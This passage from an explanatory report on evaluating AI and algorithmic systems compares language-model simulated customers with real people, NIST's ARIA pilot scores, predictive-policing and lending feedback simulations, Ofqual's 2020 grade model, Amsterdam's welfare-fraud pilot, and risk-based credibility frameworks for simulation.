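where M is the simulator's frequency and H the human one. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people were polite in 15.3%, which gives a similarity of about 48. The researchers then average six scores: four for behaviour, one for how closely the agent's success rates match those with people, and one for how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while separate groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers.

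This index has the same weakness as other averages. GPT-4o scored only 31.5 for its style of communication, yet the agent's success rates with GPT-4o as the simulated user were among the closest to its success rates with people. If the benefits office wants to know how many claims its chatbot will handle correctly, it may not matter much that simulated claimants say "please" too often, but it would matter if the office wanted to know how the chatbot responds to angry messages.

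A low success rate doesn't show that a simulator is realistic either. The agent did worse with four models specially trained to imitate users or human behaviour than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following complicated instructions. Some didn't stay in the user's role and introduced themselves as customer-service staff.

Telling a simulator to act more like a human had mixed results. On 50 tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and show frustration.

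| Behaviour | People | Standard instructions | Instructions to be more human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages with a change of plan | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| Messages containing a dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |

The simulator became less polite and held back more information, as intended, but it also became too uncertain. Its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its success rates moved further from people's. A tester who adjusts a simulator to match people on one behaviour therefore has to check the others again, preferably against conversations not used in the adjustment.

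The people in the study were also acting, since they had no real air purifier to return. A participant who has to look up an invented postcode may write more curtly than a real customer. The researchers used a language model to remove conversations in which participants had made too little effort or strayed from their role. If some of these participants were just confused, the true success rate with people would probably be lower than 63.6%.

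Neither this study nor the similar one by Seshadri and colleagues described below tested more than one agent with people. They show that simulation can give the wrong success rate for an agent, but not whether it ranks agents in the wrong order, which matters more to a buyer. If simulated customers raised every product's score by 14 points, the ranking would stay the same. The ranking could change if one product is good at getting missing details from customers and another relies on customers to volunteer them, because simulated customers who volunteer everything would hide the first product's advantage. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, and reporting whether the ranking stays the same.

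### Differences between groups of people

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks. The agent was based on GPT-4o throughout. They chose the tasks by running each candidate five times with a simulated customer and taking three from each of six difficulty levels, which ranged from tasks the agent always failed to tasks it always completed.

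By design, the agent's average success rate in these simulated runs was 50%. With Americans it was 45.2%, which looks like a good match, but the average hides larger errors in opposite directions. On the tasks the agent had always failed in simulation, it succeeded with 30.8% of people. On those it had completed in 60% of simulated runs, it succeeded with only 39.0%. To measure the mismatch without letting such errors cancel, Seshadri and colleagues use

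calibration error = Σ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|,

where hᵢ and sᵢ are the success rates with people and simulated users at difficulty level i, and wᵢ is the share of human conversations at that level. For the Americans it was 15.1 points.

Part of this error is probably due to chance. An agent that completes a task in 20% of simulated runs in the long term still has a 33% chance of failing it five times in a row (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and the task would then count as one it always fails. In new runs, such tasks would look easier even with the same simulated customer, and some of the tasks the agent completed five times out of five would look harder. Testers can avoid this problem by using one set of simulated runs to sort the tasks and another to compare with people.

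Comparisons between groups of people don't have this problem, since every group faced the same pool of tasks. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with White speakers of standard American English and 39.4% of those with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained significant after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second figure comes from only 22 people. The researchers recruited by race and dialect together, so they can't fully separate the effect of dialect from that of other differences between the groups. Among people aged 18 to 34, differences between countries were smaller and could have been due to chance.

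A standard simulated customer yields one success rate, so it can't reveal a gap like this. The benefits office could write profiles for claimants who speak different dialects, but it would still need to check those profiles against real speakers. However, Seshadri and colleagues found that telling simulated users to be less polite reduced the mismatch for some groups, which is more encouraging than the result from Zhou's longer list of instructions.

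The choice of simulator also affects the result. On all 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 simulated the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. A supplier could raise its product's score by almost nine points just by switching simulators, so testers should name the model they used and ideally repeat the test with several simulators.

The causes of failure also differed between simulated and human customers. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with each group, matched for difficulty. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers. In the failures with people, they blamed the agent alone for 24.5% and the customer alone for 62.2%. A developer who sees only simulated failures might concentrate on how the agent handles orders, when clearer questions would prevent more failures with real customers. However,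 some of the human errors may come from the role-play, since a participant can misread the instructions and return the wrong item, while a real customer usually knows which item is broken.

Camp and Ohno-Machado (2025), in *Enhancing Patient-Centric Communication*, had language models respond to hospital discharge summaries as people with different levels of education would, then compared the responses with real people's answers. Models given the reader's education level produced accurate and usable medical guidance 88% of the time, but the study still found critical gaps. High accuracy can be a fault in a simulated patient, because a simulated reader who understands nearly everything is little help to a hospital trying to find out which sentences confuse people.

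### Disagreements about what counts as success

τ-bench's automatic grader often disagreed with the people who took part. Among the 495 human conversations, participants judged the task successful in 70.6% of the cases that the grader had failed. They considered it unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those the grader had passed.

Both the grader and the customer can misjudge an agent. The grader accepts only one final state of the database, so it can reject another acceptable solution, and later audits found errors in some of τ-bench's tasks and grading. Customers can't see the database, so if an agent adds a suitcase to the wrong booking and confirms that everything is done, they may leave satisfied. The grader also passes an agent both for completing a request and for correctly refusing one that company policy forbids, although these outcomes feel very different to a customer.

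Using a language model to rate the conversation introduces another bias. GPT-5.1 rated the agent much higher than people did on seeming human and on willingness to use it again, but slightly lower on completing the task. The benefits office would do best to record the final decision and the claimant's opinion separately, because a claimant can be happy with wrong advice and still have an incomplete claim.

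### Scripted prompts and real testers in NIST's pilot

The ARIA programme, whose invented scenarios stand in for real uses, has tested the same applications with both fixed prompts and people. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, describe its pilot, to which five organisations submitted seven applications. There were three scenarios: discussing a television series without spoilers, planning meals and planning trips. Each application went through three kinds of test:

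- model testing, in which testers enter a fixed script of prompts
- red teaming, in which people try to make the application break its rules
- field testing, in which people use it for a purpose of their own, such as planning a meal they would like to eat.

NIST combines the results in its Contextual Robustness Index, or CoRIx. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) explains the calculation and applies it to three applications. Trained annotators answer questions about each conversation, such as whether the application broke a rule or gave outdated information. Red teamers and field testers also fill in questionnaires. NIST converts every answer to a scale from 0 to 10, where higher means riskier. It summarises the answers to each question, then summarises those results across questions. In red teaming and field testing, it averages the annotators' score with the testers'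 score. The overall result is the highest of the three test scores.

| Application | Scripted prompts | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, trips | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| B, television | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| C, meals | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

The scripted prompts gave the lowest risk score of the three tests for A and B, but the highest for C, at over twice the field-testing score. Greenberg and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for C's result: field testers may have missed problems that annotators noticed, the application may handle automated single prompts badly, or the prompts may not resemble the way people plan meals.

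The first explanation can be checked against the published scores. Annotators also judged the field-testing conversations, and five of their questions were the same as for the scripted prompts. Averaged over those five, C's score is 6.30 for the scripted prompts and 2.84 for field testing. The same kind of trained annotator found fewer problems when real people used the application, so unnoticed problems can't explain most of the gap. The same calculation gives A 0.72 for the scripted prompts and 2.13 for field testing, and gives B 2.29 and 2.88.

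The third explanation is plausible because the script was very short. NIST (2025) published three prompts for television, eight for meals and five for trips. Seven of the eight meal prompts are about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, with variations such as a nut allergy, a budget of $50 or a request for meat that is as raw as possible. The eighth asks whether the ingredients should include cheese. Some are worded as replies to the application, although the tester wrote them in advance. An application that plans this one barbecue badly gets a high overall score, however well it plans other meals. The samples of people were also small, with 19 field testers and 51 red teamers.

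The method of summarising also affects the scores. NIST took the median of five questions on the field testers' questionnaires. B's results on these were 5, 1.67, 5, 5 and 0, which have a median of 5 and a mean of 3.33. Using the mean would lower B's field-testing score from 4.29 to about 3.46. Red teaming would then be its riskiest test, and its overall score would fall to 3.55.

NIST warns against comparing the three applications. They did different tasks, and the scores don't yet include any estimate of uncertainty, so a buyer should not conclude from the table that A is safer than C. Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024), in *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan*, had already said that the programme was not a contest to find the most accurate model, and barred participants from making claims about their performance.

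The pilot also does not compare general tests with use-case-specific ones, because all three kinds of test used the same scenarios, and none of these came from a particular organisation's work. It compared scripted tests with interactive ones, which differed in both their inputs and their treatment of time. The published scores also used different measures of error, because only people could fill in questionnaires. The barbecue prompts covered a narrower subject than the meals that field testers chose for themselves.

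Future rounds may be more specific to particular uses. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* reports that agencies and industries will be able to adjust the robustness scores to their own risk tolerance. The benefits office could then give more weight to wrongly stopped claims, but it would still have to supply conversations that resemble those of its claimants.

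## Simulations and case reports of decisions about people

A lender has to make a loan to find out whether the applicant will repay it, and a benefits agency finds mistakes mainly in the claims it investigates. Their decisions therefore affect the data they later use to check or retrain their software. Testers can study this effect in a closed-loop simulation but not by replay. Predictive policing, in which software uses crime records to decide where to send patrols, is a clear example.

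### How patrols can distort crime records

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models predictive policing with an urn of balls. A police officer visits one of two neighbourhoods, A or B, each day. The urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, labelled with its neighbourhood. Each morning, someone draws a ball, sends the officer to that neighbourhood and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the urn gains another ball with the same label. In the simplest version, residents report nothing, and the officer finds crime at the neighbourhood's true rate.

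Suppose the urn starts with one ball of each type and both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate. The first recorded crime is equally likely to come from either. If it comes from A, the urn then holds two A balls and one B ball, so the next recorded crime has a two-thirds chance of coming from A as well. After two recorded crimes, the possibilities are:

- three A balls and one B ball: ½ × ⅔ = ⅓
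- two of each: ½ × ⅓ + ½ × ⅓ = ⅓
- one A ball and three B balls: ½ × ⅔ = ⅓.

An even split, the correct answer, is no more likely than either of the other outcomes. In the long run, A's share of the patrols settles at a random level, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%. But an urn that starts with many balls stays close to its original mix. If it started with 609 A balls and 379 B balls, matching the numbers of past incidents in two Oakland districts, A would keep getting about 62% of patrols even if crime were equally common in both.

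Now suppose a visit to A finds a crime 10% of the time and a visit to B 11% of the time. If x is A's share of the balls, the chance that the next recorded crime comes from A is

0.10x / (0.10x + 0.11(1 − x)).

A has 10/21 of the crime, so it should get 47.6% of the patrols. The formula gives that share when x is 50%, but once A's share of the balls has fallen to 47.6%, the formula gives 45.2%, and at 45.2% it gives 42.9%. Fewer visits to A lead to fewer recorded crimes there, which lead to even fewer visits. Ensign and colleagues prove that B eventually gets all the patrols.

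This can take a very long time. If the urn starts with ten balls of each type and both types grow at their average rates, B's share does not reach 75% until the officer has recorded about 2.4 million crimes. The process is faster when crime rates differ more or the software discards old records. Ensign and colleagues simulated the two Oakland districts with estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug crimes a day, and gave every ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day. Over 1,000 simulated days, the share of patrols sent to the first district moved towards 100%, although that district had only 56.7% of the two districts' crime. They report similar results when no balls disappeared.

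Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, because they enter the records wherever the officer happens to be. If reported and discovered crimes have equal weight and both match the true rates, A's long-run share is

x* = (1 + κ)/2 − √[((1 + κ)/2)² − sκ],

where s is A's true share of crime and κ is the sum of the two crime rates divided by B's rate minus A's. For rates of 10% and 11%, κ is 21 and x* is 11 − √111, or 46.4%, close to the correct 47.6%. In the Oakland example, the busier district would get about 60% of patrols instead of 56.7%. These errors are small, but they depend on residents reporting crime equally well everywhere, and Ensign and colleagues cite evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime.

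As a remedy, they also propose discarding more of the records from places that the police visit often. Suppose an officer goes to neighbourhood A on 90 days and neighbourhood B on 10, and finds crime on a tenth of visits to each. The officer records nine crimes in A and one in B. If each record from A is kept with a probability of 10% and each record from B with a probability of 90%, an average of 0.9 records remains from each. Weighting each record by the inverse of its neighbourhood's chance of a visit has the same effect, and is a form of the importance sampling that testers use for rare failures.

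Ensign and colleagues then applied the filter to PredPol, a commercial system whose algorithm treats crimes like earthquakes that can cause aftershocks. In 300 simulated one-year runs, the ordinary version's predictions fluctuated wildly and did not settle at the correct rates. With the filter, they were still noisy but fluctuated around the correct rates. These comparisons varied what the system learned over time and kept the underlying crime rates the same. The filter may fail if officers find crime more easily in some places than in others, because reweighting visits cannot correct for that.

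### Drug crime in Oakland

The Oakland data came from Kristian Lum and William Isaac, who had demonstrated the loop a year earlier in *To predict and serve?* (2016). They applied PredPol's published algorithm to the city's records of drug crime from 2010. To estimate where people used drugs, they created a synthetic population of likely users from public health surveys. According to The Markup (2021), they found that the software would have sent police disproportionately to Black and Latino neighbourhoods. When they added the crimes that extra patrols would discover, the software's predictions moved further from the estimated rates of drug use, and it kept sending police back to the same places.

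The first finding depends on the synthetic population, which places drug use near people's homes, although some drug crime happens elsewhere. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group, where Lum worked, defends this choice in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* by noting that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. The feedback finding depends less on the population estimates, since it follows whenever police find more crime where they patrol more and the software learns from those records.

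The study did not use PredPol's actual predictions for any police force, so it can't show how strong the loop is in practice. A force might put little weight on crimes that patrols discover, or leave out drug offences. Measuring the effect requires field data. For example, *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, by Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, used data from a randomised trial to study arrests. Such a trial still has trouble measuring crimes that nobody discovers, which a simulation can include by assumption.

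### Loans over many rounds

Lending can also look fair in a one-step test and become unequal later. Suppose a lender approves everyone who has never defaulted. It starts with two groups of 1,000 new borrowers, and no new applicants join later. The chance of repaying each loan is 90% in the first group and 70% in the second. The lender approves everybody in the first round, so a one-step test finds equal access. After five rounds under the same rule, 590 people in the first group can still borrow but only 168 in the second.

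*Simulating Eutopia* (2026) reports that a 2020 study, apparently *Fairness Is Not Static* by D'Amour and colleagues, similarly found that single-step analyses fail to predict long-term behaviour even in a lending model with two groups and a fixed pool of applicants. It also cites 2018 work by Liu and colleagues in which a fairness rule harmed the group it was meant to protect after just one round of feedback. This can happen if the rule leads a bank to make loans that people can't repay, since a default damages their credit.

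Eutopia simulates a lender and a population that reacts to its decisions. The lender learned by trial and error under six objectives that combined profit with some form of fairness. Under objectives based on equality of opportunity, which usually means that creditworthy people in each group have the same chance of approval, a fifth to a quarter of each group never received a loan, and the disadvantaged group's access to loans kept falling. Only one long-term objective, which measured fairness by people's outcomes rather than by the lender's decisions, achieved equity between groups, within groups and over time. Under all six objectives, a lender that took people's reactions into account made more profit than one that did not.

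How well these results apply to a real bank depends on the rules that govern the simulated people. If borrowers in the first example could apply again two years after a default, the gap between the groups would be smaller. *FairSense* (2025), a tool that simulates lending, opioid risk scoring and predictive policing, takes its settings from earlier studies and describes its results as what-if analysis. It compares those results with other analyses, not with later events. In its policing simulation, as in the urn model, long-term fairness depends heavily on how much crime police discover outside the hot spots. But two simulations can agree because they share a mistaken assumption. For opioid scoring, the tool's creators knew of no earlier long-term study to compare with.

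A bank could run a stronger check by starting the simulator with its records from five years ago and comparing the simulated applications and defaults with the real ones that followed. This would test the simulated population under the bank's old policy, but people might react differently to a new one. The bank would still need such a check if language models played the applicants, because simulated customers behaved so differently from real ones in the study by Zhou and colleagues.

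### Ofqual's replay of the 2019 exams

In 2020, students in England could not sit their summer exams. Schools instead submitted a grade and a rank for each student in each subject. Ofqual, the exams regulator, expected many of these grades to be too generous and designed a statistical model to adjust them. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains the model and its tests.

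For each grade, the model first predicts the percentage P of a school's students who should get that grade or better:

P = c + r(q − p),

where c is the percentage among the school's past students, and p and q are the percentages that national patterns predict for its past and current students from their earlier exam results. The weight r depends on how many students have such results on record. In Ofqual's example, 42.7% of a school's past students got a B or better, p is 38.3%, q is 43.7% and r is 0.89, so P is about 47.5%. The school has 35 students, so the 17 whom teachers ranked highest get a B or better. Exam boards then make small adjustments to keep national results on target.

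Ofqual tested 11 versions of this kind of model to choose between them. It used each one to predict 2019 grades from earlier data, then compared the predictions with the grades students had received. The simulation's inputs were highly specific to the use case, since it used the same exams and many of the same schools. But teachers had not ranked their students in 2019, so Ofqual ranked the students by their exam marks from that year.

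The test therefore took one of its main inputs from the results it was trying to predict. Ofqual wrote that the only limitation of this substitution was that some students would be tied. But in the example school, if the model predicts the right number of each grade, ranking students by their exam marks gives every student the right grade. If a teacher swaps the 17th and 18th students, two grades are wrong. A random ranking would match only 21% of grades on average. Teachers would do much better, but the replay doesn't show how much better. Ofqual acknowledges elsewhere in the report that its accuracy figures assume correct rankings.

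The tests also lacked the grades that teachers would submit. The model relied on these wholly or partly when a school had few students in a subject, because the school's past results were then a poor guide. On 2019 figures, this rule would have affected about a fifth of entries for A-levels, the exams students usually take at 18. The main accuracy tests left the rule out. Ofqual simulated it separately by assuming that teachers would raise 30% of students by one grade, which was at the high end of earlier research. Applied to all the 2019 results, that assumption would put 33% of grades at A or above, compared with the actual 25.2%. Teachers were more generous than this in 2020, when 37.7% of the grades they submitted were A or above.

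Ofqual reported that in 51 of 55 A-level subjects, over 90% of predictions were within one grade of the real result, after it excluded schools with fewer than ten students in the subject. For GCSEs, usually taken at 16, the figure was at least 99% in English language, English literature and mathematics. This measure is lenient, because giving every A-level student a B would have been within one grade for about 68% of results in 2019, and a single grade can decide whether a student gets a university place. Ofqual's main measure was how often the prediction exactly matched the real grade. It found that this rate was similar to how often ordinary marking produces the grade a senior examiner would give. But unlike the replay, ordinary marking also has to put the students in order.

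The fairness checks compared schools with different mixes of students and found mostly very small effects. One of the largest was in GCSE history, where a rise of ten percentage points in the share of white students eligible for free school meals was associated with an over-prediction of 1.6 points at grade 4. Such averages can hide errors for individuals. If a school has had no A* grades in recent years and its new students have similar earlier results, the formula predicts none this year. Its best student, however exceptional, could then get an A* only through the final national adjustment.

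When Ofqual used the model, it lowered 39.1% of the A-level grades teachers had submitted and raised 2.2%. Nationally, 27.6% of the resulting grades were A or above, fairly close to the 2019 share, as the government had wanted. But students eventually received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated grade, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020). Under that rule, at least 37.7% of A-level grades must have been A or above.

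We can't tell from the reversal how accurate the calculated grades were, because nobody sat the exams and there are no true results to compare them with. The replay tested the statistical part of the process by varying the year of the inputs, but it didn't test the teachers' rankings. Ofqual could have tested those by asking a sample of teachers to rank their students before an ordinary exam, although it had little time and there were no exams that summer.

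### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam was able to test its system, Smart Check, on live applications for welfare benefits. Smart Check gave each application a risk score based on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits, and selected applications for investigation. Investigators can ask for bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes, so being flagged by mistake can be stressful. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of those it investigated.

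Amsterdam measured bias by the share of each group's applicants who were wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* puts this share at 17.7% for non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% for Dutch ones under the original model. Among the applicants it flagged, however, the model was wrong about 33.3% of the non-Dutch and 39.6% of the Dutch, which suggests the opposite bias. The city preferred the first measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

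The city tested the original model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the applications the model flagged, without any consequences for the applicants. After finding bias, the city reweighted past cases in the training data, for example by giving less weight to cases in which people with non-Western nationalities had made significant mistakes. It then tried the new model on live applications in 2023. The table combines Lighthouse's results with those in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

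| Who or what selected applications | Difference by nationality | Difference by gender |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often | Wrongly flagged women more often |
| Original model, past applications | Wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants 30% more often | Wrongly flagged men 14% more often |
| Reweighted model, past applications | Almost no difference | Some difference remained |
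| Reweighted model, live applications | Wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often | Wrongly flagged women 22% more often |

Before the pilot, internal tests showed a 20% improvement in accuracy over caseworkers. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. Lighthouse later found that, even before reweighting, the model was more likely to flag full-time parents by mistake than other applicants. Reweighting increased this gap, which the city had not checked.

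The training data also differed greatly from ordinary applications. Of the roughly 3,400 past investigations in the data, over half were labelled as deserving investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. Lighthouse's figures for Dutch applicants imply that the original model flagged about 44% of the cases that deserved investigation and 26% of the others. In those figures, 47% of cases deserve investigation, so 40% of the flags are wrong. If only 7% did and the model's error rates stayed the same, 89% of the flags would be wrong. The true percentage among new applicants is uncertain, but this explains why a threshold that works on past investigations can flag far too many people in live use.

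Lighthouse reports that this is roughly what happened. The pilot led to more investigations, and the chance of finding a case that deserved investigation hardly changed. A higher threshold might have solved that problem, but Lighthouse found no similarly simple explanation for the reversal of the bias.

The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favourable account. It says that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The sources also differ on the pilot's dates and on whether caseworkers reviewed the same applications in parallel. If they did not, the city had no direct comparison with its old method.

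The accounts of bias may be easier to reconcile, because a large relative difference can still be inconclusive. The model processed nearly 1,600 live applications. If half came from women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, the relative difference would be 22%. But the gap of 2.2 percentage points would have a margin of error of about three points, so chance could explain it. Chance would be a less likely explanation if both rates were twice as high. A longer pilot would have given more certainty, and the project's manager wanted another 12 months, but more applicants might then have faced needless investigations.

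In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not rule out discrimination. The city had spent an estimated €500,000 on it, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte. The pilot revealed problems that the tests on past data had missed, before the city adopted the system permanently. But the applicants were new, the decisions had consequences, and staff were working with the model's advice, so the results don't show which of these changes caused the problems.

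In March 2022, an advisory council of benefit recipients and their advocates had already told the city to stop. The council considered it disproportionate to profile every applicant when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Better testing would not have resolved this objection to the system's purpose, which would apply even if the model had made equal numbers of mistakes in every group.

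### How often such failures happen

Neither case shows how common such failures are. To estimate that, we would need to know how many comparable systems were used as well as how many failed. The Pulitzer Center's article cites at least 11 cases of US states using algorithms to help distribute benefits, often with troubling results. Even if all 11 failed, the failure rate would be 55% if states had used 20 such systems and 1.1% if they had used 1,000.

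Well-documented cases are also unusual. Journalists and campaigners look for harm, so a system that works for ten years without causing any may never be reported on. A harmful system may also go unreported if its owner keeps its records secret. Amsterdam gave Lighthouse its documents immediately, whereas Lighthouse had fought for over a year to get similar material elsewhere. Lighthouse attributes this openness to the city's efforts to build a fair model. The number of victims also doesn't indicate how many systems fail, since a single state, Michigan, falsely accused 40,000 people of unemployment fraud.

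Case reports can also make software look worse than the people it replaces if they don't examine those people's decisions equally closely. When Amsterdam stopped the pilot, it went back to caseworkers whose decisions, by its own analysis, were biased against women and Dutch nationals. A fair estimate would require listing the systems before anyone knew how they would turn out, following all of them for the same length of time, and measuring the errors of the people they replaced.

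## How assessors choose between general and specific tests

In most published procedures, assessors first identify the decision that a test result will inform. They then choose between general and specific tests based on how much harm a wrong decision could do. Engineers who simulate medical devices have developed this approach in the most detail, and regulators have since borrowed parts of their method for AI.

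### Evidence in proportion to risk

A company can simulate how blood flows through a new heart valve to predict whether the valve will damage blood cells. Each company used to follow its own rules for such simulations, with no agreement on how much proof was needed. According to Morrison, Hariharan and colleagues, this led the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) to develop a common method with device companies and software suppliers. ASME published it in 2018 as V&V 40 ("V&V" stands for verification and validation). FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) is the agency's final guidance for manufacturers on using this method.

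The manufacturer first states a question of interest. In a talk, Pathmanathan (2024), an FDA scientist, advises asking about the real world rather than the model, and avoiding questions as broad as "Is the device safe?" A better question is whether the device resists cracking under the worst repeated loads it is likely to undergo. The manufacturer then defines the context of use: what the simulation covers, how its results will help answer the question, and what other evidence, such as laboratory or animal tests, will contribute.

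Assessors then consider the model risk, the possibility that the simulation leads to a wrong decision that harms someone. This risk depends on influence, which is the weight of the simulation compared with the other evidence, and consequence, which is the harm a wrong decision could do, including how likely that harm is.

The manufacturer then plans its evidence in proportion to the risk. Pathmanathan lists eight kinds of evidence, including checks of the code and comparisons with laboratory tests, and each can be more or less thorough. A laboratory comparison might use one sample, several samples, or enough for a statistical conclusion. The manufacturer judges whether the evidence is enough when planning it and again once the results are in. Slides on the IMAG wiki, a site for biomedical modellers, suggest redefining the context of use if the plan is not achievable, which changes the risk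 and therefore the evidence required.

NAFEMS, an association for engineering simulation, points out that planning first limits the amount of simulation, physical testing and paperwork. Planning first also makes it harder to choose a pass mark to fit the results.

The 2023 guidance covers simulations based on physics or other first principles but not standalone machine-learning models. FDA's 2025 draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, applies the same ideas to AI that produces evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs, and gives two hypothetical examples.

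| | Drug A, in a clinical trial | Drug B, in a factory |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which participants can go home after a dose instead of staying under observation? | Do the vials contain the right volume? |
| Role of the AI | Predicts who is at low risk of a life-threatening reaction | Checks images of every vial |
| Other evidence | None | Staff measure a sample from each batch |
| Influence | High | Low |
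| Consequence | High | High |
| Model risk | High | Medium |

A company rates the consequence without considering how it uses the AI, so adding a second check lowers only the influence. In the benefits office, too, wrongly stopping a claim does the same harm whoever makes the mistake. But if a caseworker looks at every flagged upload, the software has less influence than if a flag stops the claim automatically, so the office could accept a less demanding test.

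This reasoning works only if the other evidence would catch the same errors. Suppose one in 1,000 vials of Drug B is underfilled, at random, and staff measure 50 vials per batch. The sample has only about a 5% chance of including an underfilled vial (1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). Staff would notice if a machine underfilled the whole batch, but the AI would be almost the only protection against scattered errors. Rating the AI's influence separately for each type of error would therefore be safer.

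Another weakness is that companies rate their own risk. NAFEMS contrasts this with NASA's simulation standard, which sets a required level of each checking activity for each level of risk. NASA's approach gives less freedom to a company with a product to sell, but fixed levels may be a poor fit for a wide variety of medical devices. In its draft guidance, the FDA encourages companies to discuss both the risk rating and the plan with the agency early.

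The two risk factors have spread to other fields. CMAC's *Stage 3* uses them for pharmaceutical models, and prostep ivip (2024), an industry association, includes them in its framework for simulation in the car industry. ASME's *VVUQ 40.1* (2026) presents a worked example in which a simulation identifies the worst-case size of a knee implant part, which helps engineers choose what to test physically for fatigue.

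Under this method, a general robustness score counts as evidence only to the extent that it is relevant to the context of use. Such a score may be enough for a low-risk use, for which the FDA may ask for very little information about the model. For a high-risk use, the company would have to show that the conditions and errors covered by the score match those in its own use.

### Virtual tests of vehicles and defence systems

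Regulators who accept simulated drives as evidence also have to judge the simulator. The EU's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, require manufacturers to show that their simulation tools are credible. Manufacturers must document what the tools can and cannot do, where the input data came from, and what experience their users have. They must also check the software for errors, identify which inputs affect the results most, compare simulated results with physical tests, and estimate the remaining uncertainty.

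These EU rules are binding. The UN's forum for vehicle regulations, WP.29, published similar checks as non-binding guidelines. In 2024 it began work on a binding regulation for automated driving, with a target date of mid-2026.

Ul Haq and colleagues found with their steering networks that a simulator accurate enough for one system may not be accurate enough for another. Companies that exchange simulations also face this problem. prostep ivip (2025) proposes a qualitative credibility level that product managers and other decision-makers can understand.

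The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains why a specific simulation can be expensive. The most realistic kind runs the system's actual software in real time, with simulated sensors and surroundings. The government therefore needs rights to the software and experts who can update the simulation as the software changes. Testers then have to validate the simulation, but live tests usually cover only a small part of the conditions they care about. If the system's behaviour can change abruptly, they may have no sound way to validate the simulation for conditions with no live data.

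The guidebook still considers simulation necessary, because live tests can't cover enough situations and some would put people in danger. To control the cost, it suggests a series of increasingly detailed simulations, using the detailed ones to check the simplifications in the simpler ones. The benefits office could run 10,000 claims through a simulation in which every claimant replies correctly to letters, 500 through one in which simulated claimants make mistakes, and 30 with volunteers. If the volunteers made different mistakes from the simulated claimants, the office would know which assumption to correct before relying on the larger runs.

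### Singapore's process for language-model applications

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) publishes a Starter Kit for testing applications built on language models. Singapore AISI describes an adapted version of its process:

1. Identify the risks by asking what the system can do, how it could fail, how much harm each failure would do and which safeguards might not work. Use the answers to decide how much testing is necessary.
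2. Build a realistic environment. Testers should reach the system in the same way as users, with the same tools, filters and memory, but without affecting live services.
3. Collect test cases that match the system's purpose, cover the relevant topics and failures, and reflect how people really write to it.
4. Measure both the result and the steps that led to it, such as whether an agent used the right tool.
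5. Compare results across categories and read the logs to find out why failures happened.
6. Set pass marks that suit the use.

According to the guide, public benchmarks are an acceptable starting point but are insufficient for most applications. The guide also describes a useful way to combine general and specific testing: testers start with a small set of realistic cases and add variations and perturbations. For example, the office could take 50 past claims and apply the blurring, rotation and cropping from a general suite. Singapore AISI recommends comparing such expanded data with real user logs and asking experts to check it.

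Selecting cases from every category helps find failures, but the office has to reweight the results by how often each category occurs in its own cases before using them to predict its workload.

The guide suggests two ways to set pass marks. Testers can list failures that are unacceptable however well the system does otherwise, then fix and retest the system until none remain. Where no absolute standard exists, they can compare the system with an earlier version, a similar product or people doing the same job.

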